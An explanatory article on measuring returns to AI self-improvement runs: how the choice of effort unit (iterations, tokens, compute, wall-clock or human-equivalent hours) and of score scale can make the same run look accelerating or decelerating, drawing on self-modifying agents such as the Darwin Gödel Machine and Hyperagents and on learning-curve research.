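# Choosing the unit of effort when measuring returns to AI self-improvement

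## What counts as effort in a self-improvement run

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to build a better AI system, which in turn helps to build the next. Writers disagree about how strong this feedback must be for the term to apply. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, noted that some authors use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to its further improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for growth that needs no people. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term strictly in *When AI builds itself*, for a system that can design and develop its own successor autonomously. The company writes that it has not reached that point, although it hands a growing share of its AI development to AI systems.

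Researchers can study self-improvement directly, on a small scale, in agents that rewrite their own programs. An agent consists of a language model, which reads and writes text, and a harness. The harness is the instructions, tools and control code that let the model act, for instance by opening files and running commands. In most of these experiments the model stays fixed and the agent changes only its harness. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several such agents, including the Gödel Agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. They are named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the newer agents try a change and test the result.

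A self-improvement run is a series of attempts at improvement, each scored on a test. The gain is the rise in the score, and the effort is whatever the run consumes to obtain it. Choosing a unit of effort is difficult because a run consumes several things, which may not always increase together.

### One iteration, step by step

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, for example, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from a simple coding agent, a fixed language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. They scored it on two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. Each iteration (one cycle of proposing a change, testing it, and keeping or rejecting it) had four steps.

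The system begins by picking a parent at random from an archive of earlier versions. According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), which analysed the released logs, a version's chance of being picked is proportional to σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c), where s is its score between 0 and 1, c is the number of children it already has, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A version that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine children its weight drops to 0.05, about the same as that of an untried version that solves only a fifth of its tasks. By design, the run therefore spends part of its effort on weak versions, in case one of them leads to better ones.

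The parent then examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a feature that might help, and writes that feature into a copy of its code. One such change let the agent replace a specific string in a file, where the original tool could only overwrite the whole file.

Next, the new version is tested in stages. It first attempts 10 tasks, to check whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a version that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts more tasks, for a total of 200.

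Finally, the system keeps or discards the new version. It keeps any version that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores below its parent. Scores fell twice along the line of descent that led to the best agent on SWE-bench, at iterations 4 and 56. The gain from an iteration usually means how much it raises the best score so far, which in a run like this is often zero.

Other agents follow the same cycle with different rules. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) always chose the best version so far as the parent, with half of each version's score based on benchmark performance, a quarter on low dollar cost and a quarter on speed. This score is a sensible way to choose a parent but a poor numerator for a return, because it already rewards low cost, and dividing its rise by dollars spent would count some of the same saving twice. The paper also reported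 plain accuracy for each iteration, which avoids the problem.

### The units and what they leave out

In a note on measures of agent ability, METR (2026) treats a score as a function of expenditure, which can be money, tokens or time. Although no single physical unit covers every cost, METR adds that the ideal figure would, including the cost of running experiments as well as the costs of running the model and of human time.

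Iterations are the easiest unit to count because the system already numbers them, but they differ in how much work they involve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a broken version that fails after 10 tasks and a strong version that attempts 200 each count as one iteration. The amount of work also varies between methods. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) reports that 40 iterations of HyperAgents, a self-improving agent, used about 49 million tokens on coding tasks, while 40 iterations of a variant, Reflective HyperAgents, used about 139 million. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) replaces the compute-heavy test of each change with a language model's judgement of which of two versions looks better, so each iteration takes a fraction of the work.

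A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads (an input token) or writes (an output token). Token counts reflect the model's workload better than iteration counts do, but a token total is hard to interpret unless the report states which tokens it includes. Agents resend a long history to the model at every step, and providers keep a processed copy, called a cache, and charge less for tokens read from it. In *RLE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents on robotics work, the model GPT-6 Astra read about 2,601 million tokens, of which 2,553 million came from the cache, and wrote 12 million. Including cache reads makes the total about 43 times as large. *RSIGame* (2026), which applies self-improvement to making video games, leaves cache reads out of its token column but includes their price in its cost column.

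A token total can also miss whole stages of the loop. *The RSI Tax* (2026) counts the tokens used in an attempted update even when the agent keeps its old state. This is the right practice, because failed attempts are part of the process that produces successful ones. Counting the testing matters even more. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) names benchmark evaluation as the primary cost of both its own method and the Darwin Gödel Machine, so a total that included only the tokens used to write new code would leave out most of the cost.

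Compute is the processing that chips do, measured in operations or chip-hours. It includes work that produces no tokens. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, agents wrote reward functions, the rules that score a robot's movements during training, and each test used processing to train a simulated robot with the new function. Compute also reflects the size of the model, because a large model does more arithmetic per token than a small one of the same design. It doesn't measure human work or elapsed time, because a hundred chip-hours may take one hour on a hundred chips or about four days on one.

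Wall-clock time is the time that passes on an ordinary clock, however many machines run in parallel. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* used just under 250 processor-hours and 7 hours of wall-clock time with one model, and under 50 processor-hours and 5 hours of wall-clock time with the other. Processor time therefore differed much more between the models than wall-clock time did. Wall-clock time also includes time an agent spends waiting for a busy server. *RLE-Bench*, for example, counts the hours from the start to the finish of each run, including any such waits.

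Human-equivalent labour is the number of hours a skilled person would need to do the same work. For a single task, METR defines it more precisely as the expenditure a human would need to match the score an agent reaches within a fixed budget. If an agent achieves in one afternoon what takes an engineer 40 hours, it has done 40 human-equivalent hours of work. This measure makes very different tasks comparable, but it leaves out everything the agent consumed. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that if agents manage tasks three times as long each year while their costs also triple, their cost relative to people stays the same, and that if their costs grow faster, they become less competitive even as the tasks get longer.

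Money can combine tokens, chip-hours and wages in one sum, at the price of depending on rates that change from month to month.

### Marginal and average return

A return is gain divided by effort, measured in a unit such as points per hour. The marginal return is the gain from the next unit of effort. In a log that records one score per iteration, the closest available estimate of it is the iteration's gain divided by the effort it took. The average return is the total gain so far divided by the total effort so far.

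A run is accelerating in a given unit of effort if its marginal return rises as effort accumulates, and decelerating if its marginal return falls. An agent that gains 10 points in its first hour and 8 in its second is still improving, but its run is decelerating when effort is measured in hours. On a graph of score against effort, the curve bends upward if the run is accelerating and flattens if it is decelerating.

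Many researchers expect self-improvement to decelerate. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, observes that a system must generate and check new material in every round while the gain per round typically shrinks, so each further unit of improvement takes more effort. In other words, the marginal return on effort falls. The small runs offer little evidence of acceleration. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues let agents rewrite even the procedure they use to improve themselves. They report that some of the learned procedures also helped on a new kind of task, but that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

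Measuring marginal returns from a single run can mislead. METR warns that scores along one run match scores from separate runs with different budgets only if the agent bases its actions on the past alone, not on how much budget remains. The agents in *Hyperagents* receive the number of iterations left, so they could plan around it. The tenth iteration of a long run may then yield something different from the tenth iteration of a run limited to ten.

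### An invented run in four units

This table uses invented figures for an agent that starts with a score of 20% and reaches 53.6% after five iterations. The last three columns give the marginal return in each unit, except in the bottom row, where they give the average return over the whole run.

| Iteration (invented data) | Gain (points) | Wall-clock hours | Tokens (millions) | Human-equivalent hours | Points per hour | Points per million tokens | Points per human-equivalent hour |
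|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 40 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 8 | 14 | 3 | 32 | 0.57 | 2.67 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 9.8 | 4.5 | 25.6 | 0.65 | 1.42 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 6.75 | 20.5 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 10.1 | 16.4 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Whole run | 33.6 | 55.5 | 26.35 | 134.5 | 0.61 | 1.28 | 0.25 |

The run is decelerating when measured per iteration, with the gain falling from 10 points to 4.1, but accelerating when measured per hour, with the gain rising from 0.50 points to 0.85. The gain per million tokens falls from 5.0 points to 0.4, and the gain per human-equivalent hour stays at 0.25 points throughout.

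In an ordinary run, the return to effort can rise, fall or stay constant depending on the unit. Suppose the gain falls by 20% from each iteration to the next. The researchers spread the tests over more machines as the run goes on, so the hours per iteration fall by 30% each time and the return per hour rises. The agent also learns to attempt every task several times and pick the best answer, so token use grows by 50% each iteration and the return per token drops quickly. Meanwhile, the changes themselves get smaller, so the time an engineer would need to make them falls by 20% each iteration and the return per human-equivalent hour stays constant.

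The bottom row is a poor guide to what a sixth iteration would gain. The run averaged 1.28 points per million tokens, but the fifth iteration gained only 0.41 per million, so a forecast based on the average would be about three times too high. A forecast based on the average of 0.61 points per hour would be too low, because that average includes the slow early iterations.

A claim that AI has begun to improve itself at a growing rate implies that the marginal return to effort is rising. From this one run, a person could argue for that claim by measuring effort in hours, against it by using tokens, and for no change by using human-equivalent hours. The choice of unit also matters for the largest claims of this kind. For example, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its previous pace. Pace is progress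 per unit of calendar time, so the estimate alone does not show whether each chip-hour or hour of labour now yields more.

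## How a change of unit can reverse the trend

A different unit changes the measured effort per iteration but not the gain. Whether the return rises or falls over successive iterations depends on how fast the gain per iteration changes relative to the effort per iteration.

### The reversal condition

Let P(n) be the score after n iterations and E(n) the total effort spent by then, in any unit. If both are smooth curves, the slope P′(n) is the gain per iteration and the slope E′(n) is the cost per iteration. Dividing one by the other gives the marginal return:

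R(n) = P′(n) / E′(n)

Differentiating this quotient shows how the return changes as the run goes on:

R′ = (P″E′ − P′E″) / (E′)² = R × (P″/P′ − E″/E′)

R is positive as long as the score is rising and each iteration takes some effort. The return therefore rises exactly when P″/P′, the proportional growth rate of the gain, exceeds E″/E′, the proportional growth rate of the effort per iteration.

A log records separate iterations, so ratios take the place of derivatives. The gain ratio is each iteration's gain divided by the previous iteration's gain, and the effort ratio is defined the same way. The return rises if the gain ratio is larger than the effort ratio. When gains are shrinking, the return can rise only in a unit in which the effort per iteration shrinks faster.

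The invented run in the previous section fits this rule. Its gain ratio is 0.8 throughout. The effort ratio is 0.7 in hours, so the return per hour grows by a factor of 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, at every step. The effort ratio is 1.5 in tokens, so the return per token shrinks by nearly half at every step. In human-equivalent hours, the effort ratio is also 0.8, so the return stays level.

The trend reverses between two units whenever the gain ratio lies between their cost ratios, as 0.8 lies between 0.7 and 1.5. The return per token equals the return per hour multiplied by the conversion rate, which is the hours of work per token. In the invented run, a million tokens went with 10 hours of work in the first iteration and less than half an hour in the fifth. This roughly 21-fold drop outweighs the 1.7-fold rise in the return per hour, so the return per token falls.

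On real logs, the ratio test fails if an iteration gains nothing, because the next gain ratio then requires dividing by zero. Small gains are also hard to tell from chance. When an agent solves half of 60 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 6 points, so a single gain of 4 points is weak evidence of improvement. Grouping iterations into blocks helps with both problems, and the test works the same way on blocks. In the invented run, the last three iterations together gained 0.87 times as much as the first two. They took 0.63 times as many hours and 4.3 times as many tokens, so the return again rises per hour and falls per token.

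### Order within a run and between runs

If the iterations of a run follow one another, a later version has consumed at least as much effort as an earlier one in any unit. Changing the unit therefore stretches some parts of the horizontal axis and squeezes others, but it doesn't change the order of the versions or their scores. The best version is still the best, and the score still falls between the same versions.

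If every iteration takes the same amount of effort, E″ is zero and changing the unit only rescales the returns. For example, if each iteration takes exactly two hours, the return per hour is always half the return per iteration, so the trend has the same shape in both units. More generally, two units can show different trends only if the ratio between them changes during the run.

Changing the unit of effort can reverse the ranking of two runs, even if neither accelerates or decelerates in either unit, because the runs can use different numbers of tokens per iteration. Suppose one agent gains 3 points per iteration and uses 10 million tokens each time, while another gains 2 points and uses 2 million. After ten iterations, the first agent leads by 30 points to 20. After 20 million tokens each, the first has completed two iterations and gained 6 points, while the second has completed ten and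 gained 20.

Published comparisons often leave open whether a change of unit would reverse the trend. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) discusses the results of OpenAI's models o1 and o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy. The best score rose from 32% with o1 to 88% with o3. But the low-compute version of o3 used more than 10 times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1, and the high-compute version used more than 1,000 times as much. OpenAI's published results did not compare the two models at the same cost. Ord thought o3 was probably better for the money, but that the public data were only weak evidence of this.

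Even in a single unit, the ranking of two runs can depend on the size of the budget, so a ranking needs to specify both the unit and the budget. The same essay points to a METR chart of performance on machine-learning research tasks, in which the human curve was steeper than those of 2024 AI models and rose well above them as the time allowed increased.

### Logarithmic effort axes

Many charts of AI performance use a logarithmic effort axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the effort by the same factor. This lets one chart show costs from cents to thousands of dollars, but it also changes how the curve bends.

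A straight line on such a chart means that P = a + b ln E, where a and b are constants. The marginal return is then b/E, which halves every time total effort doubles, so a run that decelerates severely looks steady. Forethought contrasts this with the more familiar chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, such as the usual plot of Moore's law, the exponential rise in the number of transistors on a chip. A straight line on that chart represents exponential progress but makes it look more modest than it is. A logarithmic effort axis has the opposite effect, because steady gains along a straight line require exponentially rising effort.

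The invented run would look nearly straight on a logarithmic token axis. After the first iteration, it gained between 5.9 and 6.9 points for each doubling of its cumulative tokens, while its return per token fell steeply.

A curve can bend upward when effort is plotted on a logarithmic axis, although the marginal return is falling. The slope on that axis is proportional to the marginal return multiplied by the effort so far, so the curve bends upward whenever the return falls proportionally more slowly than effort grows. For example, suppose the score equals the square root of effort. Going from 1 unit of effort to 4 raises the score by 1, going from 4 to 16 raises it by 2, and going from 16 to 64 raises it by 4. Each step quadruples effort, so the steps are equally wide on the logarithmic axis and the curve gets steeper. But the average gain per unit of effort halves from one step to the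 next, from a third of a point to a sixth and then a twelfth.

The shape is also weak evidence of how an agent achieved its gains. Ord compared OpenAI's chart for o1 with results from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which ran a model on each problem up to thousands of times and kept the best answer. This method also produced roughly straight lines between scores of about 20% and 80%. A self-improving agent could therefore produce the same shape just by learning to make more attempts.

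If both axes are logarithmic, a straight line represents a power law, in which the score is proportional to effort raised to a power equal to the line's slope. If the slope is less than 1, the run is decelerating even though the line is straight.

### Why the data may not reveal the right unit

The reversal condition shows what follows from each choice of unit, but not which kind of effort caused the gains. Testing which unit best fits the record cannot settle this when effort grows at a steady exponential rate.

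Suppose a team doubles its effort every month and the efficiency of its AI system equals the square root of cumulative effort, which corresponds to a returns parameter r of 0.5. Cumulative effort then also doubles every month, so efficiency doubles every two months.

| Month (invented data) | Cumulative effort | Efficiency | Effort spent on the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
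| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 6 | 64 | 8 | 48 |

Progress accelerates over calendar time, since efficiency rises by 1, then 2, then 4 in successive two-month periods, but it decelerates relative to effort, since each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much effort as the one before. When effort doubles every month, plotting efficiency against calendar time is equivalent to plotting it against the logarithm of effort.

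Every row of this table would fit equally well if efficiency doubled every two months for reasons unrelated to the team's effort, such as better tools from elsewhere, and the rising effort were wasted. Any mixture of the two explanations would also fit. The logarithm of cumulative effort rises linearly with the number of months, so no calculation from this table can separate the effect of effort from the effect of time.

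The explanations imply different rates of progress if effort stops doubling. Suppose that from month 6 the team spends a constant 32 units a month, the same as in the month before. If cumulative effort drives progress, the next doubling of efficiency needs 192 more units and takes six months, and the one after that takes two years. If progress depends only on time, each doubling still takes two months.

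In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined data on 13 OpenAI models. They measured progress by log-perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Like the estimate of Anthropic's pace, these rates are per unit of calendar time, so the speed-up may only reflect OpenAI spending effort faster.

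### The same problem in learning curves

Economists and engineers faced this problem decades earlier when studying manufacturing costs. Theodore Wright observed in 1936 that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a constant factor each time cumulative production doubled. This relation, now known as Wright's law or the experience curve, treats production as the effort that lowers costs. Under a rival account, a generalised form of Moore's law, costs fall exponentially with time, regardless of how much is produced.

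Devendra Sahal showed in *A theory of progress functions* (1979) that Wright's law and an exponential fall in cost over time coincide if production grows exponentially. Let cost be y = B exp(−mt) and cumulative production be x = A exp(gt), where t is time, m is the rate at which cost falls and g is the rate at which production grows. Solving the second equation for time gives t = ln(x/A)/g, and substituting this into the first gives y = B (x/A)^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with an exponent of m/g. An analyst who plots cost against cumulative production will therefore find an experience curve even if production had no effect on cost.

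Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested how often this happens in practice in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected annual costs and production for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each year, they fitted the competing laws to the earlier data alone and compared the resulting forecasts with actual later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. In almost every case production had grown roughly exponentially, and the measured experience exponents clustered tightly around Sahal's m/g.

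Nagy and colleagues combined both explanations in one equation, with time and cumulative production as separate causes. This model fitted past data well but made large and inconsistent forecasting errors, so they dropped it from the final comparison. They concluded that distinguishing the two laws would require enough cases in which production did not grow exponentially, and their database had none.

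Uneven growth in effort makes it easier to separate the effect of experience from a steady trend over time. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) showed this for noisy data by relating each year's change in log cost to that year's change in log experience. If experience grows by the same percentage every year, their equation reduces to a constant yearly percentage fall in cost, which is Moore's law. The more the growth of experience fluctuates, the more precisely one can estimate its effect. Unfortunately, most of the 51 products and technologies in their data had followed smooth trends.

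The Second World War provided the fluctuations, because military demand in the United States shot up and then fell for reasons that had little to do with the cost of the equipment. Ford, for example, began producing its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached a peak of 400 a month by September and had cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling as production dropped. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, combined 152 monthly series on labour productivity with cost data on more than 500 military products. They attributed the fall in costs in roughly equal parts to experience and to a time trend independent of it, though the balance varied widely between products.

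Wright's law uses production as the measure of effort, but analysts can use other measures, and the result depends on which they choose. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, studied 28 areas of technology and found that Sahal's relation also held for patents and revenue. The exponent of the power law changed with the measure of effort, while the rate of improvement over time did not. This is because the exponent is m/g, and each measure has its own growth rate g. Suppose a research programme's tokens double every month, while its chip-hours and efficiency both double every two months. Efficiency will then be proportional to chip-hours but only to the square root of tokens. An analyst using chip-hours would report constant returns, while one using tokens would report sharply diminishing returns, even though both fits would be perfect.

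The trend over time fitted well in all 28 areas, but patents fitted poorly in 9 of them. An earlier version of the study (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) reported that Sahal's relation gave poor estimates where the number of patents had not grown exponentially. This is evidence that patents were not the driver of progress in those areas, and it could be found only because patent growth there was irregular.

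Steady effort also makes the right unit hard to identify on a small scale. *Observation, description, and prediction of long-term learning on a keyboarding task* found that the number of trials and the hours of practice predicted typing speed equally well. For a self-improving agent, researchers can vary the effort by running some iterations with large token budgets and others with small ones. If larger budgets produce larger gains, tokens matter, and if not, the number of iterations may be the better unit.

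### The scale of the score

The scale used for the score also affects the trend. An agent that goes from 40% to 50% on a test gains twice as many points as one that goes from 90% to 95%. But the first agent has removed only a sixth of its failures, while the second has removed half.

Log-odds are a common alternative to percentages. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Raising a success rate from 40% to 50% raises the odds from 0.67 to 1, a gain of 0.41 in log-odds. Raising it from 90% to 95% raises the odds from 9 to 19, a gain of 0.75. The second improvement is therefore larger in log-odds, even though it is half the size of the first in percentage points.

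A percentage point adds the least in log-odds at a score of 50%, where it adds 0.04, and adds more towards either end of the scale, such as 0.21 at 95%. Switching from percentages to log-odds therefore makes a run look more like it is decelerating below 50% and more like it is accelerating above 50%. The invented run climbed from 20% to just over 50%. Its return per human-equivalent hour is constant in percentage points but falls by about a quarter in log-odds. Its return per hour rises throughout in percentage points, but in log-odds it dips at the second iteration before rising.

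Log-odds are infinite at scores of 0% and 100%. *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models act on needs that users have not stated, avoids this by adding half a success and half a failure. With k successes in n attempts, the formula is log((k + 0.5)/(n − k + 0.5)). This correction makes the log-odds of extreme scores depend on the number of tasks. A perfect score has log-odds of 4.8 on 60 tasks and 6.0 on 200, so an agent could appear to improve only because it attempted more tasks.

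*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares accuracy with the logarithm of one over the error rate, which roughly counts the nines in a reliability figure (three for 99.9%). Under common assumptions about how training compute improves a model, each halving of the error rate takes around 90 times as much compute. Each such increase adds the same amount on the logarithmic scale but less and less accuracy, with a gain of 5 points from 90% to 95% and only half a point from 99% to 99.5%. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the right scale depends on what the user values. That last half point may matter little to someone who checks every piece of an agent's work, but a great deal to someone who wants to leave the agent alone on long tasks.

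The same progress can look far faster when measured by task length than by failure rate. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used thousands of workers' judgements of AI output on labour-market tasks, and estimated that the length of task AI could handle at a given success rate doubled about every 2.7 months. For the same models over the same period, the failure rate for work of average-worker quality took between 2.3 and 3.1 years to halve.

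Speed tests allow an even wider choice of units. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) scores agents on how much faster they make existing programs run. If an agent makes a program 2, then 4, then 8 times as fast as the original, each gain in raw speed is twice the one before, while the gains in log speedup are equal. The share of running time saved rises to 50%, then 75%, then 87.5%, so each gain is half the one before. The same three improvements can therefore look accelerating, steady or decelerating depending on the unit of performance, even before anyone chooses a unit of effort.

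If the score is an average over tasks, changing its scale can reorder the versions within one run, which changing the unit of effort cannot do. For example, a version that doubles the speed of two programs saves an average of 50% of their running time. A version that makes one program eight times as fast and leaves the other unchanged saves an average of only about 44%, but its average log speedup is higher, at 1.5 doublings instead of 1. *Accelerate Bench* applied different scales to its own results. On two of the scales, the top two agents and the last kept their places, but several in between changed order.

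Pass-or-fail scoring can also make steady improvement look like acceleration. Suppose an agent must get all ten steps of a task right. If its reliability on each step rises from 70% to 80% and then to 90%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 3% to 11% and then to 35%. Equal improvements on each step raise task success by 8 points and then by 24. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) used this kind of reasoning to argue that many sudden abilities of language models were products of the scoring, because the jumps became smooth curves under continuous measures.

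Some sudden jumps in score remain when a continuous measure replaces pass-or-fail scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to do addition, starting from many random settings, and scored each model on a continuous measure based on the token it predicted worst. The results still fell into separate clusters, with few models in between. A sudden rise in a run's score is therefore worth checking on a continuous measure. If the rise also appears there, pass-or-fail scoring alone did not cause it.

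## Counting by iteration and by wall-clock time

The gain per hour of a self-improvement run is the product of two rates:

gain per hour = gain per iteration × iterations per hour

The gain per iteration reflects how much progress the agent makes in each attempt. The number of iterations per hour also depends on how fast the machines are, how long the tests take and how many attempts run in parallel. In the invented run, the return per hour rose only because the iterations got shorter.

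*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports that AiScientist, a system of AI agents, spent 23 hours improving a program that detects insults. In 74 experiment cycles, it raised the program's score from 0.903 to 0.982, where 1 is perfect. The gain was about 0.0011 per cycle, or 0.0034 per hour at 3.2 cycles per hour. Running the same cycles twice as fast would have doubled the gain per hour but left the gain per cycle unchanged. AiScientist was improving a program rather than itself, but the arithmetic is the same for a self-improving agent.

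### The case for iterations

Counting by iteration follows the order of cause and effect in a run. A new version can influence only the attempts that start after it exists, either as the parent that writes the next change or as an example for later versions to study. If an agent is getting better at improving itself, the effect should therefore appear from one iteration to the next, however fast the machines are.

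Counting iterations also requires no price or hardware data. Anyone with the log can repeat the count years later, after chips and prices have changed, and moving the same run to a faster server doesn't change the count.

### What one iteration can hide

Iterations can differ in size within one run, as they do in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests versions in stages. If more versions pass the early stages as the run goes on, later iterations involve more work, and the return per iteration will look better than the return per task attempted.

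A second difficulty is that iterations in a branching archive can be counted in several ways. *Hyperagents* (Zhang et al.) lets each pass through the loop select several parents, each of which produces a child. Suppose such a run makes 80 passes with two parents each and gains 18 points, and nine successive changes lead from the original to the best version. The gain is then 0.23 points per pass, 0.11 per version produced, or 2 per change along the line of descent.

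The last figure understates the effort because it leaves out every side branch. Those branches were probably useful, since agents in *Hyperagents* that kept only their newest version made little progress. Distance along the line of descent is more useful for deciding which ancestor deserves credit. Zhang and colleagues used it to find versions with good descendants, multiplying each descendant's improvement by 0.6 for every change between it and the ancestor. A 10-point improvement therefore counted as 6 points after one change and about 2 after three.

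One iteration may also contain many trials, and an agent's best result will improve with more trials even if it learns nothing. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the gain from rewriting a harness comes from this effect. It used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and gave each method five attempts per task. Harness evolution revised a shared harness after each round. Parallel sampling kept the original harness and made five independent attempts. Sequential refinement also kept the original harness, but gave each new attempt a summary of the one before. All three methods could use the tests that check whether a task is solved.

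Averaged over three models, the original harness solved 67.6% of tasks in a single attempt and the evolved harness solved 69.7%. When a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, harness evolution reached 79.0%, parallel sampling 82.0% and sequential refinement 87.1%. Most of the apparent gain from evolving the harness therefore came from trying five times. But on long games, Wang and colleagues found that, with equal budgets, adapting the harness to each game beat sequential refinement by 80% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and by 11% on another.

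Running more trials also makes it more likely that one will score high by chance. METR (2026) ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The best result so far appeared to improve in the runs with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but when METR measured the agents' final programs again, it found no improvement over the starting point. Re-testing the best version with fresh trials is an easy way to guard against this error, whatever the unit of effort.

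### From generations to function evaluations

Researchers in evolutionary computation faced the same problem long before agents began rewriting their own harnesses. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, creates new ones by altering and combining them, and scores each with a fitness function. Each round is called a generation and corresponds roughly to an iteration. Scoring one candidate is called a function evaluation.

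*CIXL2* (2011), a paper on a method for combining candidates, explains why researchers commonly stop their algorithms after a fixed number of evaluations instead of generations. Evaluating candidates takes most of the running time, and different designs can evaluate very different numbers of candidates per generation. The paper's experiments stopped after 300,000 evaluations.

Ravber, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum number of generations as a stopping criterion considered harmful*, measured how the stopping criterion affects comparisons between algorithms. They ran seven algorithms under four stopping criteria, on 36 standard problems and one real-world problem, and ranked them with a chess rating system. In one case, an algorithm used 50 times more evaluations in a single generation, so it had a considerable advantage when every algorithm ran for the same number of generations. Changing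 the stopping criterion changed the rankings by a statistically significant amount. Ravber and colleagues concluded that this calls the validity of most published work into question.

Researchers continued to count iterations after the practice had been criticized. *Metaheuristic optimization of power and energy systems* (2020), a review of metaheuristic algorithms in electrical engineering, reports that, surprisingly, many publications still used a maximum number of iterations as their only stopping criterion. The review suggests giving every algorithm the same computation time when comparing performance, and recommends that ordinary runs stop after a set number of iterations without improvement.

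That last rule can end a self-improvement run too early, because flat stretches are normal. AiScientist raised its best score 18 times in 74 cycles, so at least 56 cycles brought no improvement. If every cycle had the same 24% chance of setting a new best, a stretch of five cycles would be flat about a quarter of the time, even though the system was still improving. A stretch of 20 would be flat less than 0.5% of the time. Five flat cycles are therefore weak evidence that such a run has plateaued, and 20 are much stronger evidence.

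For a self-improving agent, the nearest equivalent to a function evaluation in evolutionary computation is one attempt at one test task. Counting task attempts accounts for the difference between testing a version on 10 tasks and testing it on 200. But it measures effort less well than counting function evaluations does, because a fixed fitness function usually takes about the same amount of computation each time, while an agent may learn to use ten times as many tokens on the same task. The count also omits the work of writing each change to the agent.

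Evaluation counts do not show the benefit of parallel hardware either. *GPU Based Differential Evolution* (2024) proposes a benchmark for evolutionary algorithms that run on graphics chips, which can score many candidates at once. Each algorithm gets at most 5 million evaluations on problems with 50 variables and 10 million on problems with 100, and researchers record the smallest error and the wall-clock time. If the algorithm reaches the target early, they also record how many evaluations it used. Researchers could likewise fix the number of task attempts in a self-improvement run and record the hours it takes.

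### Improvement@k

Iterations are more informative when a comparison holds most other things fixed. Zhang and colleagues designed such a comparison in *Hyperagents*, where each agent consists of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the code. Their metric, improvement@k or imp@k, measures the skill of the meta agent. A meta agent M starts from a task agent A and produces up to k new versions with a search procedure G. On a set of tasks T, the metric is

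imp@k(M, A, G, T) = max score(A′) − score(A)

where A′ ranges over the versions produced. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues chose the best version by its score on validation tasks, then reported how much it improved on separate test tasks. A lucky test score therefore could not decide which version won.

The same meta agent, M, writes every change, even if a new version contains a better one. Otherwise, the result would mix M's initial skill with whatever skill it acquired along the way.

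Zhang and colleagues set k to 50 and asked the agents to grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They compared the initial agents with agents from earlier self-improvement runs on two other tasks, reviewing papers and designing reward functions for robots. The table gives the median of five runs for each combination. A value of 1 would mean a rise from no correct grades to all correct.

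| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Median imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Initial | From earlier runs | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| From earlier runs | Initial | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| From earlier runs | From earlier runs | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

Starting from the same task agent, 50 iterations gained nothing with the initial meta agent and 62 percentage points with the later one. This is good evidence that the earlier runs had raised the gain per iteration on a task they had not included. The later meta agents had acquired performance-tracking tools and a memory of what had worked. Self-improvement runs do not always produce transferable skills like these, since meta agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to the same earlier tasks scored 0.0.

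The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The initial task agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format. There are only four possible grades, so an agent that learned the format and guessed at random would get 25% right. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the metric treats all gains as equal, although going from 0.7 to 0.8 is usually harder than going from 0 to 0.1.

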